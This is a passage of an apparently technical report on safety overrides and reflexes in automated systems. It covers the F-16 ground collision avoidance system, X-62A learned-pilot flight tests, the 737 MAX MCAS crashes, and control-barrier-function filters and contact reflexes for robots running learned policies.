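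The second requirement concerns *nuisance activations*, which occur when the system works as designed but the pilot didn't need it. F-16 pilots can switch the system off. If needless interventions lead a pilot to do so, the harm from a false alarm includes every later crash the system would have prevented. The rule in the first section seems to favor an early response only if we ignore those crashes and count just the interrupted training run, which is much less harmful than a crash. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, report that pilots of small civilian aircraft often ignore or disable warning systems that go off too readily.

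The system therefore has to wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. To find out when that is, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain in different conditions and start a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Lyons and colleagues use the term *nuisance budget* for the time between this limit and the last moment at which a full-strength recovery would clear the ground. For the F-16, it was about 1.5 seconds.

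Earlier attempts had defined nuisance by height above the ground. Time is a better measure because the same height can be comfortable in level flight and alarming in a dive. Pilots also wanted the recovery to be forceful, since a gentle one would have to start sooner. The manoeuvre matches what they learn in training.

Edwards Air Force Base reports that a test programme in 2010 carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. Engineers later reduced the nuisance to pilots further by adjusting the path predictions, recoveries, height margins and the way the system communicates with them.

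Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the biggest reason they trusted the ground avoidance system was that it avoided false alarms. These pilots had extensive experience with the system, so their views may not represent those of pilots in ordinary squadrons.

Another risk is that a pilot who trusts the system to always step in may fly more aggressively. The arrowheads show how close the aircraft is to a takeover. They help pilots act before the system does, as the designers intended, but they could also help someone fly closer to the ground than before. Lyons and colleagues raise this as a possibility but don't report that it has happened.

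### Lives saved and remaining gaps

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives a higher count of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither source dates its count, so the higher one may include a later save.

In an early case, the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing run a split second before impact, according to Air Force Magazine. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over a Nevada range in 2020. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

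These counts depend on a judgment that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgment is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious, but less certain when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later.

The developers estimate that the system could prevent 98% of such accidents, but it depends on accurate navigation and an accurate map. It also can't help if it has switched itself off, if the pilot has overridden it, or if the aircraft doesn't carry it. In 2019, Gahan noted that US bombers and transport aircraft had no such system.

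The FAA VAIL project states that the F-16 has had no accidents of this kind since the system was installed. That claim can be true only of aircraft that carried the system. In December 2020, an F-16 flew into the ground in Michigan, killing its pilot. The Air Force Safety Center's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash* attributes the accident to spatial disorientation and lists degraded GPS tracking as a contributing factor. Poor position data is one of the conditions in which a system like Auto GCAS would be least able to help, though this is not evidence that it failed.

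### Simplex and the recoverable region

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a general pattern for controlling a complex system safely, called the *Simplex architecture*. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, trusted controller when the system is about to become unsafe. Crenshaw (2008) explains that this combination keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one. Auto GCAS fits this pattern, with the pilot as the complex controller.

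The monitor has to act while the system is still in the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can still prevent harm. The first section called this the safe set. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues treat finding this region as a key step in deciding when to switch.

For an aircraft diving towards flat ground, a simplified version of the region is easy to calculate. Let $V$ be its speed, $\gamma$ the angle of the dive below horizontal, $\tau$ the time it takes to roll upright, $n$ the strength of the pull in g, and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. With the wings level, Gahan's equations for the aircraft's motion imply that the dive becomes shallower at a rate of $g(n-\cos\gamma)/V$. If the speed stays constant and the pull reaches full strength at once, the height needed to recover is

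$$H = V\tau\sin\gamma + \frac{V^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}$$

The first term is the height lost while rolling and the second is the height lost while pulling up. The aircraft is in the recoverable region when it is higher than $H$. For a jet at 200 metres per second that takes one second to roll and pulls at 5 g, the figures are:

| Dive angle | Lost while rolling | Lost while pulling up | Height needed |
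|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 35 m | 15 m | 50 m |
| 30° | 100 m | 134 m | 234 m |
| 60° | 173 m | 480 m | 653 m |

At 600 metres in a 30° dive, the jet is well inside the region. It loses 100 metres a second, so it has about 3.7 seconds before it reaches the edge. A system that takes over 1.5 seconds before the edge would do so at 384 metres. In a 60° dive at the same height, the jet has already left the region, and even a perfect pull-up would not keep it from hitting the ground. At 300 metres per second, the steeper dive needs about 1,340 metres (4,400 feet) of height, so a takeover at 4,000 feet, like the one over Nevada, can still be a last-moment rescue.

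Gahan describes the 1.5 seconds in one place as the time left before impact and in another as the time left to start a successful recovery. Only the second can be right for steep dives, because in the example's 60° dive the pull-up alone has to begin about 2.8 seconds before the jet would hit the ground.

A weaker response shrinks the region. At 2 g, which is close to the limit for many large aircraft, the pull-up from the 30° dive takes 513 metres instead of 134. The system would have to take over much earlier, when an alert pilot might see no danger. Extra escape routes can partly compensate. In test flights of a small aircraft, LeClair and colleagues found that a system with several routes could avoid most nuisance activations with a much gentler pull than they had expected to need.

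The monitor must also be set for what the simple controller can do at the time. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, warn that physical damage can change how a system moves and make the original design unworkable. If damage limited the jet in the example to 3 g, recovering from the 60° dive would require 1,083 metres. A monitor still set for 5 g would wait until 913 metres, which is too late. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, add that existing backup controller designs set no deadline for returning the system to safety.

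### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to fly like other aircraft. The US defence research agency DARPA used it to test learned policies in its Air Combat Evolution programme. According to DARPA (2023), the first flights, in late 2022, used algorithms from four developers, and a human safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong.

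In 2023, the learned policies flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that engineers added rules about the F-16's structural limits shortly before the live tests. A policy also had to show that it could routinely fly safely before it was allowed to control the aircraft.

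The safety pilots were the final override. Edwards Air Force Base explains that the Air Force had historically prohibited machine learning in flight because of the risk and the lack of independent control, so the pilots could disengage the AI themselves. They never did so during the dogfights, though the two people on board did switch between AIs to compare them. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A during a simulated engagement, and FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

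This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how often the policies would need an override in regular use. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) reports 21 test flights. Even if no safety pilot had intervened in any of them, the result would be consistent with a true intervention rate of up to about 13% of flights. The team also made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the testing, so the flights did not all test the same system. A safety pilot may also tolerate a risky manoeuvre that an automatic monitor would have stopped, or stop one that the monitor would have allowed.

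*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the hazards of a separate, planned test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft in formation with another. Minimum and maximum altitudes would keep the aircraft away from the ground, an automatic override would prevent it from hitting the other aircraft, and a safety pilot would back up both.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests of an automatic safety filter on the X-62A in September 2024. The filter used control barrier functions, which the next section explains. A human was flying the aircraft, so the tests show that the filter can run on a real jet, but not how it would work with a learned policy that might behave in ways no pilot would.

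### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was a handling aid, not a collision reflex. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward. When the wings met the air at a steep angle, the engines added lift that made the nose easier to raise than certification rules allowed. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up.

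The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Indonesia's final accident report, published in 2019, found that the sensor on the first aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control column, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released it, MCAS started again. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. Boeing's pilot manuals had not described the system.

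A pair of cut-out switches could stop MCAS completely, but a crew had to work out that they needed them. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's tests of how pilots would respond had left out the other alarms that a false sensor reading would set off. The Ethiopian crew used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. They appear to have turned the electric power back on, after which MCAS activated again.

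LeClair and colleagues do not class an activation as a nuisance if it could become dangerous unless the pilot intervenes. By that standard, MCAS broke the first of Auto GCAS's requirements, to do no harm. Its arbitration rule did not check whether the trigger was genuine or limit how far repeated activations could move the stabiliser. The crew's resistance also interrupted MCAS only temporarily, although their 20 attempts to raise the nose were good evidence that something was wrong with the system.

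Before letting the MAX fly again in 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration required changes that addressed each of these problems. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and switches off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column alone.

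## Robots with learned policies and a safety filter

The F-16's ground avoidance system takes complete control of the jet and then hands it back. A robot's safety filter can take over gradually, slowing a movement slightly at first and stopping it only when it is about to become dangerous. The filter flown on the X-62A used the same mathematics. More recently, engineers have placed such filters beneath *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A robot running such a model can put a bowl on a cabinet when asked, but it may knock over a milk carton on the way.

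### A speed limit that depends on distance

The filter needs a number $h$ that measures the robot's distance from danger. It is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative beyond it. A *control barrier function* is a measure of this kind for which the robot always has some command that keeps $h$ from falling too fast. The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly $h$ may fall. At each step, the filter solves

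$$u_{\text{executed}} = \underset{u}{\arg\min}\ \lVert u - u_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $u$ is a command to the motors, $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ would change under that command, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot may approach danger. This is the smallest safe correction from the first section, with a precise condition for which commands count as safe. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed the method in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016). They had cars in mind, and designed it for controllers that repeatedly solve such a problem while the system runs.

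Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.2 metres from a wall. If $d$ is its distance from the wall, then $h = d - 0.2$. Driving towards the wall at speed $u$ makes $h$ fall at the rate $u$, so the condition becomes

$$u \le \alpha\,(d - 0.2)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the permitted speed in metres per second equals the remaining margin in metres. The table shows what happens if the learned policy always proposes 0.5 metres per second.

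| Distance from the wall | Permitted approach speed | Executed speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 m | Must back away at 0.05 m/s or faster | −0.05 m/s |

The filter does nothing until the robot is 0.7 metres from the wall. From there, the robot's distance to the limit shrinks by about 63% every second, so after three seconds it is 2.5 centimetres from the limit and moving at 2.5 centimetres per second. In theory, it never reaches the limit. The robot can therefore work slowly 0.3 metres from the wall, which it could not do if it always stopped half a metre away.

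A larger $\alpha$ interferes less but acts later. With $\alpha = 10$, the robot keeps its full 0.5 metres per second until it is 0.25 metres from the wall, and then has to brake ten times as hard, at 5 metres per second squared. If its brakes can manage only 2, it needs 6.25 centimetres to stop and has 5. The measure of danger then has to include the braking distance:

$$h = d - 0.2 - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

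where $v$ is the current speed and $b$ the strongest braking available. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a tutorial, covers limits on what the motors can do and cases where a command changes the distance only indirectly, as braking does. It also applies the method to a robot that has to walk across stepping stones.

The filter can tolerate some error in its model of the robot. Suppose a sloping floor carries the robot towards the wall at 0.05 metres per second, and the model leaves this out. The robot then crosses the limit by 5 centimetres and comes to rest 0.15 metres from the wall, where the filter's command to back away cancels the drift. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues analyse this kind of robustness in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016). A designer who knows the maximum drift can add the missing 5 centimetres to the margin.

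### Filters beneath a vision-language-action model

A wall is easy to describe in an equation, but a milk carton on a crowded table is not. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS that works out from camera images what to avoid:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton.
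2. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth measurements locate its surface in space.
3. A program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the object. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, surrounds the robot's gripper.
4. Before each movement, the filter calculates the gap between the two ellipsoids, which serves as $h$, and corrects the command if the gap would close too fast.

The correction rule is fixed, but its trigger depends on networks that learned to recognise objects. The vision-language-action model needs no retraining.

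Hu and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm controlled by the publicly available model π0.5. They chose 16 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, and placed an obstacle either near the target or in the arm's path. Over 1,600 episodes, the filter reduced the collision rate from 82.9% to 31.1% and raised the task success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success rose because the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid or blocked the target.

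On the longest tasks, however, the filter lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3%. One likely reason is that it pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training, such as unusually high above the table. Hu and colleagues observed that the model could then behave erratically and fail to return to its task. When they let the arm move but not rotate, the filter raised success on the same tasks from 35.8% to 43.8%.

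*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the filter by covering the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and by tracking the obstacle if it moves. The tests used the same model and simulated scenes, with still obstacles and with six motion patterns, one of them stationary.

| Obstacle | Parts of the arm the filter protects | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
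|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | None | 83.4% | 60.0% | 15.1% |
| Still | Gripper (AEGIS) | 30.8% | 64.9% | 49.8% |
| Still | Gripper, wrist and forearm | 27.0% | 60.3% | 51.7% |
| Six patterns | None | 65.6% | 62.9% | 29.4% |
| Six patterns | Gripper (AEGIS) | 35.7% | 62.6% | 44.9% |
| Six patterns | Gripper, wrist and forearm | 27.3% | 61.4% | 50.4% |

Agarwal's rerun of AEGIS produced collision rates within a percentage point of those Hu and colleagues reported. In the tests with six patterns, the extended filter had significantly fewer collisions than AEGIS. It also completed more tasks without a collision, but that difference was not statistically significant. An episode counted as a collision if the obstacle shifted by more than a millimetre. If only episodes in which the robot touched the obstacle are counted, the extended filter reduced collisions in these tests from 53.9% to 13.2%.

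The arm can also avoid an obstacle and then fail at its task. With stationary obstacles, the share of such episodes rose from 1.5% to 21.9% under a version of the extended filter without tracking, but the total share of failed tasks did not rise. The filter seems to have stopped the arm from completing some tasks and enabled it to complete about as many others.

Agarwal also tried the filter on a small physical arm while a person moved a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed its task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. The sample is small, and the obstacle's motion varied between episodes because a person moved it by hand.

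### Two milliseconds and a quarter of a second

Neither filter slows the robot much. AEGIS took 0.356 milliseconds per step, about 1/47 of the model's time. On a laptop processor, Agarwal's filter took a median of 2.0 milliseconds and 2.2 at the 99th percentile, while each call to the model took 177 milliseconds.

Each call to the model produced ten movements, which took the arm half a second, and the filter checked each movement just before the arm made it. The filter could therefore respond to an obstacle that had moved since the last call. But the tracker updated the obstacle's position only every five movements, so the position the filter used could be a quarter of a second old. In that time, the simulated obstacles moved up to 12.5 millimetres. Updating the position at every movement brought no clear benefit, because the tracker's estimates were already off by almost 5 centimetres on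 average.

### Collisions that remain

Hu and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the gripper from colliding if the two ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. They attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception errors and some to parts of the arm that the filter did not protect.

Agarwal's tests suggest this is only part of the explanation. When the filter protected only the gripper, the robot hit stationary obstacles in 31.3% of episodes. Giving the filter the obstacle's exact position and shape reduced this to 21.9%, and also protecting the wrist and forearm reduced it to 14.4%. The elbow and upper arm still had no protection, and the filter only approximated how the rest of the arm moves when the gripper does. The tests don't show how much each of these contributed to the remaining collisions.

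Detecting an obstacle repeatedly does not necessarily reduce collisions. In one test, the arm hit a moving obstacle in 30.3% of episodes when the filter located it only once, at the start. Running the detector again at regular intervals barely changed the rate (30.1%), because a check meant to reject false detections also rejected correct ones after the obstacle had moved far. When the obstacle stood still, repeated detection increased collisions by almost nine percentage points, because the estimated shape, an ellipsoid, kept changing. Tracking the original ellipsoid worked better than detecting the obstacle again.

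If no command satisfies the filter's condition, Agarwal's system executes the model's own action, so the filter stops overriding the model in a situation where an override may matter most. A Simplex design would already have switched to its fallback.

### Robots that withdraw from contact

A barrier filter works before contact and only for obstacles it has located. When something touches the robot anyway, a contact reflex can limit the damage. Kuehn and Haddadin (2016) designed such a reflex in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*. It is based on four levels of "pain", which are classes of signals from the robot's touch sensors.

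| Level | Kind of contact | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| None | No contact or a soft touch | Continues its task and corrects for the push |
| Light | A touch that might harm it or block its task | Retracts smoothly, then returns |
| Moderate | A strong collision | Retracts faster and further, then returns |
| Severe | A collision that may have damaged it | Abandons its task, supports only its own weight and yields to pushes |

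After a severe collision, the arm can't resume its task until a person intervenes. This makes the system much less flexible, but a damaged arm could make the damage worse by continuing to work. The arm also becomes stiffer after repeated contacts, which makes it harder to push out of position.

The design includes an artificial skin with three layers of simulated nerve cells, so a deeper dent activates more of them. The physical test used an industrial arm with only one commercial touch sensor at its tip, which a person pressed with a finger. The arm responded to each level of pressure as planned. When the sensor lightly touched a cup of freshly boiled water, the arm moved each joint by five degrees and waited four seconds before returning. Kuehn and Haddadin set these values by trial and error and did not report a reaction time.

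The researchers mainly wanted to protect the robot, though they expected better reflexes to make collisions safer for people too. The two aims can conflict, because an arm that jerks away from one person could hit another.

In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) covered a whole robot arm with ten pressure pads. In normal industrial use, any contact with these pads stops the robot. In this study, a pressure rise of 6 hectopascals interrupted the task and made the arm withdraw, then return and continue. They compared a reflex that always made the same movement towards the arm's base, one modelled on human withdrawal, and one that moved the touched pad directly away from the contact.

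The 15 people who tried all three most often chose the uniform reflex as feeling safest, perhaps because it was the easiest to predict. But they judged moving directly away the most appropriate reaction to touch. The uniform reflex moves the arm the same way wherever it is touched, so it could push the arm into a person standing on the side nearer its base. The study measured how safe people felt, but not how hard the robot pressed against them.

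### Skin that bypasses the controller

The controller in that experiment read the pads about 25 times a second, or about once every 40 milliseconds. That interval is most of the 57 milliseconds a human thumb muscle takes to begin relaxing after a shock. Some electronic skins avoid part of the delay by triggering the withdrawal themselves.

City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) describes a robotic skin that produces protective movements without central processing. According to TechSpot, its sensors encode pressure mainly by how often they send pulses. When the pressure exceeds a preset threshold, the skin generates a pain signal that makes the arm recoil.

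Each sensor also sends a regular pulse to show that it is working, so the system can detect a cut or disconnected patch. Without the pulse, the controller could not distinguish a dead sensor from one that nothing was touching.

The robot arm in *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* (2025) uses an even simpler circuit. Heating one end of a material generates a voltage, and if the amplified voltage is high enough, it starts a motor that makes a preset movement. *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics* (2020) describes a design in which the skin's own circuits also learn to associate touch with pain through Pavlovian conditioning. The learned trigger then sets off an escape reflex.

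In tests of the complete prosthetic hand from the first section, the median reaction time to harmful heat was 1.39 seconds with the automatic reflex and 1.93 seconds when the wearer had to open the hand deliberately. The reflex acted as soon as the system had identified the heat, but *A hybrid sensory feedback system for thermal nociceptive warning and protection* reports that identification alone took 0.75 seconds. Bypassing a slow controller therefore saves only part of the time, and a faster heat sensor might have helped this hand more.

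*Self-reconfigurable Multifunctional Memristive Nociceptor for Intelligent Robotics* (2024) argues that pain sensors with fixed responses may detect danger inaccurately when conditions change, and proposes one with adjustable sensitivity. This could reduce false alarms, but a robot that adjusted its own sensors could also make them too insensitive to detect real harm.

### A lowest layer that is learned

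A robot arm that detects danger can usually stop, but a walking robot has no equally simple safe response, because it may fall over if it freezes in the middle of a step. This is one reason to train a robot's fastest control layer instead of programming it by hand.

The robotics company Figure did this in Helix 02, which controls a humanoid robot with three learned layers. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes them as follows:

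- System 2 interprets scenes and instructions, and sets goals.
- System 1 uses cameras, touch sensors and the robot's sense of its own position to set a target for every joint, 200 times a second.
- System 0 turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot balanced.

System 0 is a network with 10 million parameters that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure trained it in simulation to imitate more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement.

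The main gain is coordination between walking and handling objects. Lifting a plate shifts a robot's balance, and taking a step changes what it can reach. Older designs often use separate controllers for the two tasks, so the robot has to stop and steady itself before it reaches. In a four-minute demonstration, Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 actions without human help, and it closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. A programmer would have struggled to write rules for every such combination of movements.

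However, nobody can tell by inspecting the network what it will do in danger. In the wall example, an engineer can check the speed limit at every distance. With System 0, an engineer can only test many situations, and the network may respond differently in one that neither training nor testing covered. Retraining it to walk better could also change how it reacts to a push, whereas a separate filter lets engineers retrain the policy without changing the safety rule.

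System 0 is not a reflex layer by this report's definition, because it learned its response in training and its main job is to carry out System 1's commands. Even if Figure never changes it after installation, its behaviour was set by training rather than specified by engineers. Figure says that System 0 executes every motion safely, but gives no data on falls or collisions. Its announcement doesn't describe a separate safety filter, though the robot may have one. Engineers could put a fixed filter above or below a learned balance controller, but the filter would have to avoid corrections that make the robot fall.

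### Dangers that nobody encoded

A filter protects only against the dangers in its equations. Both filters for vision-language-action models protect a single object per episode, so an arm could avoid a milk carton but still knock over a glass. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model in Agarwal's system gave a plausible but incorrect name for the object to protect, so the filter protected the wrong one. These rare errors did not show up in the overall collision rate.

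Some safety rules also can't be expressed as a minimum distance. A kitchen robot has to touch a knife to use it, and a full cup is more dangerous above a laptop than above a sink. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites a filter by Brunke and colleagues whose constraints depend on what the objects are. The paper's own filter helps decide what to avoid by using the vision-language-action model's attention, the part of the network that weighs which areas of an image matter. This saves work, but the filter may miss the same objects as the policy it is supposed to correct.

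*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains one filter to follow safety rules given in words. In tests with 50 scenes per task, both this filter and separate filters trained for each rule reduced collisions compared with no filter. The filters worked more reliably when they received exact obstacle positions. When they worked from images, collisions remained frequent in a grabbing task and a wiping task.

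Another option is to train the policy itself to avoid collisions. Hu and colleagues object that training usually makes safety one goal among several, so the policy may still act unsafely in an unfamiliar scene. Agarwal sees training and filtering as complementary, because training can teach general caution and a filter can enforce a rule about an object that someone has just named.

### When the safest correction leads nowhere

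A filter can also stop a robot from ever finishing its task. Suppose a charger is on the other side of a long wall, and the robot's policy always drives straight towards the charger. At the wall, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the wall. The rest of the command moves the robot along the wall until it is directly opposite the charger. There the whole command points into the wall, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. If someone pushes the robot a little to one side, it moves back to the same spot.

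*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) analyses such resting points. The filter creates them, and small disturbances don't free the robot from them. Brooks's robot Allen also got stuck behind walls, until its exploring layer chose a new destination. A modern robot could also choose a new destination, but its policy needs a signal that the filter is holding the robot back. In Agarwal's system, the policy can't observe the corrections until it has used up its ten planned movements.

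One solution is to apply the safety condition while the model is still generating its movements, so that it can plan around obstacles. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports avoiding collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completing 81.6% of tasks on Hu and colleagues' benchmark. AEGIS achieved 68.9% and 67.5% in its original tests. However, the newer method needs access to the model's internals, whereas AEGIS can correct commands from any policy that produces them in the same form.

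Hu and colleagues suggest training the policy on the unusual positions the filter pushes the robot into. Agarwal proposes feeding each correction back to the policy and adding a safe fallback. If engineers train the policy with the filter on, they also have to decide whether to credit the result to the action the policy proposed or the one the filter substituted.
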